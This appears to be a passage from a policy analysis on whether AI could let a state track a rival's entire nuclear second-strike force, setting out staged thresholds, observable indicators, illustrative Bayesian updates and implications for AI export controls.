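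American opinion is divided. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues think Russia will negotiate seriously about shorter-range nuclear weapons only after the United States has deployed more of its own. Dodge and Hochberg's article in the same issue of the National Institute for Public Policy's journal is titled *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Delaney argues that a joint slowdown of AI development could last only if each side could verify the other's compliance, and therefore recommends research on verification.

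Smaller agreements are easier to reach. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents between warships. These measures address false alarms and automated launch, which are among the most dangerous responses in the table, but they do not limit the sensors that would make a state feel vulnerable.

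In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a line for communicating with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. If the talks turn to nuclear forces, the easiest starting point would be the two countries' 2024 promise of human control, which neither government has yet given the other a way to check.

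## Which observations would show that the threshold had been crossed

A government that wants to know whether AI has undermined nuclear retaliation has to decide beforehand what would count as evidence. Lonergan doubts that anyone can do this well for advanced military AI. She argues that a state trying to stop a rival from developing it would struggle to define reliable signs that the rival was close to a tipping point. The state would also be assuming that a rival either has the capability or lacks it, and that the rival's armed forces would adopt whatever its engineers built.

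These objections are strongest if the threshold is a single point. Observers who divide it into stages can record partial progress and check whether armed forces have adopted a technology instead of assuming that they have.

### From one detection to a usable threat

1. Single detection: a hunter finds and correctly identifies one SSBN on patrol, or one launcher away from its garrison, without knowing beforehand where to look.
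2. Lasting track: the hunter keeps that submarine's or launcher's position current enough to aim a weapon, for a whole patrol or for days on the road.
3. Whole-force tracking: the hunter knows where every SSBN at sea and every dispersed launcher is at the same moment, and has weapons close enough to destroy them along with the silos and bases.
4. Confidence to act: the hunter's leaders trust all this enough to strike, or to make a threat that depends on being able to.

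The threshold that matters for nuclear retaliation is the ability to track a country's whole retaliatory force. The commander of US submarine forces already expects cheap sensors to detect his submarines occasionally, and American submarines followed Soviet SSBNs for entire patrols without modern AI. So detecting one submarine, or even tracking it for a long time, would not show that AI had changed the nuclear balance.

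Britain is an exception, because a rival that could follow its one SSBN on patrol would be tracking the entire force.

A government could measure whole-force tracking by the share of time that a hunter knows where every one of its rival's weapons is. Suppose the hunter tracks each weapon 95 per cent of the time and loses each one independently of the others. It would know where all of a rival's five SSBNs at sea were 77 per cent of the time, but would know where all of 132 dispersed launchers were for only about ten hours a year. To know where all 132 were 99 per cent of the time, it would have to track each one about 99.99 per cent of the time.

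Even if a state could track an opponent's entire nuclear force, its leaders might not be confident enough to strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but not reliable enough to justify the risk of an unprovoked attack.

A state could cross the threshold against one rival but not against others, so observers need a separate record for each pair of states. Pimpale defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. He notes that a Chinese attack on the United States would also commit Britain and France under NATO's mutual defence clause, though nobody knows whether they would honour it. China might therefore have to track American, British and French submarines.

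### What to watch, and who could see it

| Stage | Observation | Who could see it, and how early | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detection | Exercise results: hunters find a quiet SSBN without a starting position | The navies taking part, at once; outsiders rarely | Unusual sound conditions, a noisy boat, a small exercise area |
| Single detection | Sensor and drone numbers: tens of thousands in the open ocean | Rival navies, during installation | Hunting attack submarines, guarding cables, ocean research |
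| Single detection | Satellite revisit times: minutes between radar images, not hours | Anyone who follows satellite orbits, from launch | Tracking tanks and ships, commercial demand |
| Lasting track | Exercise results: a hunter follows an SSBN for a whole patrol | The hunter; the other navy only if it notices | A head start near port |
| Lasting track | Escorts: a navy guards its SSBNs further out to sea | Neighbouring navies, within weeks | Fear of sabotage, a nearby war |
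| Whole-force tracking | Patrol changes: SSBNs crowd into bastions, or far more go to sea | Governments and analysts with satellite images of ports, within weeks | A crisis, repairs, longer-range missiles |
| Whole-force tracking | Alert levels: launchers stay on the road and crews fit warheads in peacetime | Intelligence agencies, within days or weeks | A crisis, new early-warning satellites |
| Whole-force tracking | Weapons in reach: thousands of interceptors, more warheads on missiles | Rival governments, up to several years ahead | Defence against smaller states, deterring two rivals at once |
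| Confidence to act | Official assessments: a government concludes that its own second strike is unreliable | Its leaders first; the public perhaps years later | Worst-case planning, a bid for money |
| Confidence to act | Threats: a state makes demands on a nuclear rival that it used to avoid | The rival, at once | Higher stakes, a reckless leader, a bluff |
| Any stage | Submarine spending: cuts to the American Columbia or British Dreadnought programme | Anyone who reads the budgets, but years late | Rising costs, shipyard delays |

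A navy can get the most direct evidence from its own exercises. Every year it can test its best AI sonar against the same one of its SSBNs, using hunters who don't know where the submarine starts, and record whether they detect it from further away than in earlier years. A state behind in AI would learn less from this test, because its software might miss a submarine that a rival's would find.

Counts of sensors and drones only matter in relation to the area they must cover. Watching the waters open to American SSBNs would take tens of thousands of sensors, so a few hundred in the Taiwan Strait would be little evidence of a threat to American retaliation. Research projects are visible earlier but are even less specific evidence. Horowitz cites a 2019 count by the Chinese Society of Naval Architecture, which found 159 active undersea vehicle projects at more than 40 universities. That shows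 how much effort China was making, but not whether any of its drones could follow an SSBN.

Satellite orbits are hard to hide, so observers can work out how often satellites pass overhead and how far a launcher could drive unseen between passes. But observers cannot tell from the orbits how much ground each satellite images, or whether the software can distinguish a launcher from another truck.

Patrol changes are easiest to see where a force is concentrated. Russia bases about two-thirds of its second-strike capability, including seven SSBNs, on the Kola Peninsula in its far north, according to the US intelligence community's March 2026 threat assessment, as excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy. Analysts could count the submarines in port there from satellite images, as they did with six Chinese submarines in March 2026.

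According to the same assessment, Moscow sees American long-range precision weapons and future missile defences as threats to its nuclear deterrent, and Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome will make Washington quicker to use force in a crisis. If later editions listed ocean surveillance or AI-assisted tracking among these fears, that would be evidence that the two governments were losing confidence in their ability to hide submarines and mobile missiles.

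### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some state can already track a rival's whole nuclear force. A new sign should raise that estimate only if the sign is more likely when a state has crossed the threshold than when none has. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if crossed ÷ chance of the sign if not crossed)

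A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19. All the percentages in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Sign | Chance if crossed | Chance if not crossed | Estimate after the sign, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces a successful AI sonar trial | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| A state moves most of its warheads off its submarines | 50% | 2% | 57% |
| A government cancels SSBNs it is building | 25% | 5% | 21% |
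| A government keeps building them | 75% | 95% | 4% |
| No report appears of anyone tracking an SSBN fleet | 90% | 99% | 5% |

The sonar announcement only doubles the odds that the threshold has been crossed, from 1:19 to 2:19, because companies announce successful trials whether or not they can find an SSBN. That is still about a 10 per cent chance. Moving warheads off submarines multiplies the odds by 25 because a state that trusted its submarines would almost never do it, though a state whose submarines could no longer hide might well not do it either.

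Five independent signs, each as weak as the sonar announcement, would together raise the estimate from 5 to 63 per cent. But such signs are seldom independent. If a crisis over Taiwan led China to disperse its launchers, escort its submarines and fit warheads to its missiles, all three signs would have the same cause, so they could not be counted as independent evidence.

The hardest figure to estimate is how often a sign appears for some other reason. If states moved warheads off submarines in 10 per cent of cases when nobody had crossed the threshold, instead of 2 per cent, the estimate would rise only to 21 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the 2 per cent figure, the same sign would raise an estimate of 1 per cent to 20 per cent, and an estimate of 20 per cent to 86 per cent. Two analysts can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether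 a state has crossed the threshold. They can avoid some arguments by writing down, before anyone sees a sign, how often they would expect it if a state had crossed the threshold and if none had.

### What submarine budgets show about governments' beliefs

The United States is building 12 Columbia-class SSBNs and Britain four of its Dreadnought class, both meant to serve for decades. Both governments can see secret exercise results, so their spending is more informative than their speeches. Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that submarines were the "most survivable leg" of the American force and provided 70 per cent of its day-to-day nuclear capability. He said the first Columbia would begin patrolling no later than 2031, according to excerpts published by the National Institute for Public Policy.

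Continued spending is only weak evidence that submarines will stay hidden. Governments chose both designs before today's AI existed, and cancelling them would close shipyards and waste money already spent. The alternatives are also worse. An American president who thought the oceans had a 30 per cent chance of becoming transparent might still prefer submarines to silos, which an enemy can already find. Britain has no other nuclear force of its own. The table therefore gives a government that had lost confidence in its submarines a 75 per cent chance of building them anyway, so continued construction lowers the estimate only from 5 to 4 per cent.

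Newer decisions are better evidence because the government has less already invested in them. The United States plans to deploy a nuclear cruise missile at sea in limited numbers in fiscal year 2032 and to have it in regular service by 2034. Correll lists survivability among its advantages, which suggests that Strategic Command does not expect the oceans to become transparent soon. However, most of the case for the missile is that it would provide a smaller nuclear option in regional wars.

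Strategic Command does not treat stealth as permanent. Correll said that keeping America's acoustic advantage would require investment in new hull coatings, materials and large sonar arrays, even after the quieter Columbia enters service. A sudden increase in this spending, a decision to keep more submarines at sea, or a British decision to build a second kind of nuclear weapon would each be an earlier sign of worry than a cancelled submarine.

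Russia faces the most experienced submarine hunters, yet Correll expects it to finish modernising its SSBN fleet by the early 2030s despite delays. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, but has presented the weapon as an answer to missile defence.

### Secrecy, hype and belief

A state that learned to track a rival's whole force would try to keep that secret, so an absence of reports should hardly change the estimated probability that the threshold has been crossed. In the table, it lowers the estimate from 5 to about 4.6 per cent.

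A sudden stop in publication may be more informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and suspected that the work had become secret. Researchers in undersea sensing might also stop publishing if their results became valuable enough to keep secret. But a lack of news can also mean that a project failed. Horowitz describes the UUV-300, an underwater drone that a Chinese state company exhibited in 2024 and that has had little coverage since. It may have entered service secretly or failed to find a buyer.

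A rival's beliefs about a technology may matter more than how well it works. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, new technologies often go through a "hype period", when people think they work better than they do, and sometimes a later "trust gap", when they work better than people think. In a hype period, a state might put its missiles on hair-trigger alert because of a sensor that does not work. In a trust gap, a state's leaders might refuse to rely on a system that works, or its rival might ignore a real danger.

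Pimpale expects states to react before any of the large projects is complete. If they believed that AI might weaken their deterrents, they would have reason to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions, rely more on launch on warning, and target rivals' satellites and chip industries. An observer would look for these changes, among others, as evidence that a state had crossed the threshold, but they could appear even if no state had crossed it.

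It therefore helps to separate evidence of capability from evidence of belief. Exercise results, sensors and satellites indicate what a hunter can do, while patrols, alert levels and submarine spending indicate what the hunted state thinks the hunter can do. If the hunted state's behaviour changes but the hunter's capability does not, a false alarm is more likely, and the urgent task is to reassure the hunted state. If the hunter's capability changes but the hunted state's behaviour does not, the hunted state may not have noticed, which would give the hunter its best opportunity for a surprise attack.

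Announcing that the threshold is near could also be dangerous. According to a commentary on the paper by Pruet and colleagues, a state that is falling behind gradually has little to gain from attacking, but one that expects its rival to gain an abrupt, decisive advantage may feel that it must strike before it is too late. A government that publishes its indicators could lead a rival to expect such an advantage. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon.

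### Satellites or AI

Clear proof that a state could track a rival's whole force would not show that AI was responsible, because cheaper radar satellites, longer-lasting drones or a spy in the rival's headquarters might explain it. The cause matters because restricting exports of AI chips would do little to slow a threat that came mainly from satellites.

The hunter's armed forces could separate the effect of new software from that of more satellites by running the old and new software on data from small and large numbers of satellites. The table shows an invented result for a search for 100 launchers.

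| | Old software | New AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Few satellites | Finds 30 | Finds 40 |
| Many satellites | Finds 70 | Finds 95 |

AI adds 10 launchers with few satellites and 25 with many. The extra satellites add 40 without AI and 55 with it. Because each makes the other more useful, there is no single figure for AI's share of the improvement. If the satellites will be there anyway, 25 is the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to restrict AI.

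Outsiders cannot run this test, but they can track prices. If AI were making military hardware cheaper in the way Pimpale expects, the price of low-volume components such as star trackers should fall much faster than the price of materials and factory labour. If satellites became cheaper mainly because companies built more of them or launched them on cheaper rockets, AI would account for less of the drop.

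A laboratory demonstration also would not show that an armed force can use the capability. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends more on how well armed forces absorb it than on the technology. Signs that a force had absorbed AI would include trained crews, changed war plans and commanders who act on the software's reports without waiting for someone to check them.

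### Acting before the proof arrives

By the time a government could prove that a rival was tracking its whole force, the rival could already attack. A government therefore has to respond to weaker evidence, and how much evidence it needs depends on what the response costs. If a step costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*. (This assumes that the step works completely.)

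With a 5 per cent estimate, a government should take any step whose drawbacks are less than a twentieth as bad as the loss it would prevent. Decoys, quieter submarines and netting over roads probably qualify. One weak sign, which raises the estimate to about 10 per cent, would justify steps with drawbacks up to a tenth as bad as the loss, such as keeping more submarines at sea. Hair-trigger alert is different because it risks starting a nuclear war by accident. Preventive war would be unjustified even at 57 per cent, since it would probably cause the loss it was supposed to prevent.

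A rival needs earlier evidence for countermeasures that take longer to build. If a disarming capability took five years to build, the longest time in Pimpale's estimate, and the rival saw the first clear sign after two, the rival would have three years to respond. That is plenty of time to build net tunnels and decoys but far too little to design and build a new class of submarine.

Submarine programmes need the earliest evidence. Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which undersea sensing progresses ten times faster, and the science overtakes the Columbia class before its last boat first sails. The companies building AI might see such an acceleration first. Pruet and colleagues say AI developers should help governments resolve several uncertainties, including when and how AI will speed up militarily important science. A useful early indicator would be the yearly growth in detection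 ranges in secret navy trials, compared with the decade before AI tools came into use.

### Signposts in writing on AI strategy

Several recent works on AI strategy look for warning signs, but mostly in AI itself rather than in submarines or launchers. The commentary on Pruet and colleagues says that governments have no established way to measure "National Inference Compute" or "Compute Mobilization Latency" as they measure nuclear stockpiles. These terms seem to mean, respectively, the computing power a country has for running AI models and how quickly it could redirect that power in an emergency. Such measures would show how much AI a state could use for military research, but not whether that research had found a way to detect submarines.

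In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. He was illustrating how a "wonder weapon" might suddenly appear. Such an announcement would be a convenient signpost because everyone would see it on the same day. But it would be much better evidence of a threat to computer networks than to ballistic missile submarines, which depend far less on connected software.

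The most developed framework is in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. It defines eight possible futures by whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The best policy differs from one future to another.

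If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing, the essay recommends that Washington tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. If copying is easy, the essay favours preparing the country to withstand AI-enabled attacks, because export controls might only delay copying. If AI progress levels off, there is less reason to spend without limit on the most advanced AI and more reason to spread American systems abroad.

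If a country used AI to track a rival's entire nuclear force, and could not have done so otherwise, that would be evidence of how powerful AI can become, but not of how easily the rival could copy the capability. A tracking program that a spy could steal on a disk might give the leader an advantage for months, after which both sides could use it to look for each other's weapons. A system that needed thousands of satellites and decades of sonar recordings would be much harder to copy.

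RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, so governments should compare strategies instead of relying on one forecast. The essay by Sullivan and Feldman ends by advising policymakers to plan for the future they think most likely, then test their policies against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, part of a Mexican university. An AI that could find submarines is one of those dangerous cases.

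### What a crossing would mean for withholding or sharing AI

| Stage reached | What it would justify | What it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Single detection | Keeping the recordings and software involved secret | Restricting ordinary AI exports |
| Lasting track | Restricting military sensors and tracking software | Claiming that AI had ended nuclear deterrence |
| Whole-force tracking | Strict controls on advanced AI that could reach rivals, and urgent talks with them | Assuming that the lead would last |
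| Confidence to act | Treating AI as a decisive weapon against that rival | Expecting to dominate every other nuclear state |

Even after the threshold had been crossed, a government would have good reason to distinguish between AI and the other things a disarming strike requires. A country with no attack submarines, no radar satellites and few or no nuclear warheads could not disarm Russia with American AI. Selling AI to such a country would be dangerous mainly if it passed the AI on to a state that had those things. Labelled submarine recordings and programs trained to recognise launchers would be better targets for control than general-purpose models, because they are much more specific to the threat and have few civilian uses.

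The United States would also have to decide whether it wanted its rivals' weapons to stay hidden. If it did, helping rivals hide them could be as useful as withholding AI. It could promise not to build some kinds of satellites, or at least accept its rivals' decoys and covered roads. Supporters of damage limitation would want to keep the advantage and guard the AI closely. The indicator would show that this choice had become urgent, but not which side was right.

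If no state crossed the threshold, a government would still have reasons to restrict some AI exports, such as the risk of the cyberattacks Mitre worries about. But it would have less reason to believe that whoever leads in AI will be able to dictate to nuclear rivals. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a roughly thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but still have little power to coerce it. An AI lead that only made the United States richer would probably give it little power to coerce nuclear rivals either.

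A state could also lose power without anyone finding its submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leading state could weaken a rival in steps too small to provoke nuclear retaliation, or use AI to manipulate the rival's decisions. None of the observations in the table would reveal either strategy.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND offer an approach that depends less on knowing whether a state has crossed the threshold. They argue that the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives states into an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly recommend checking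 nuclear systems now for flaws that advanced AI could exploit.
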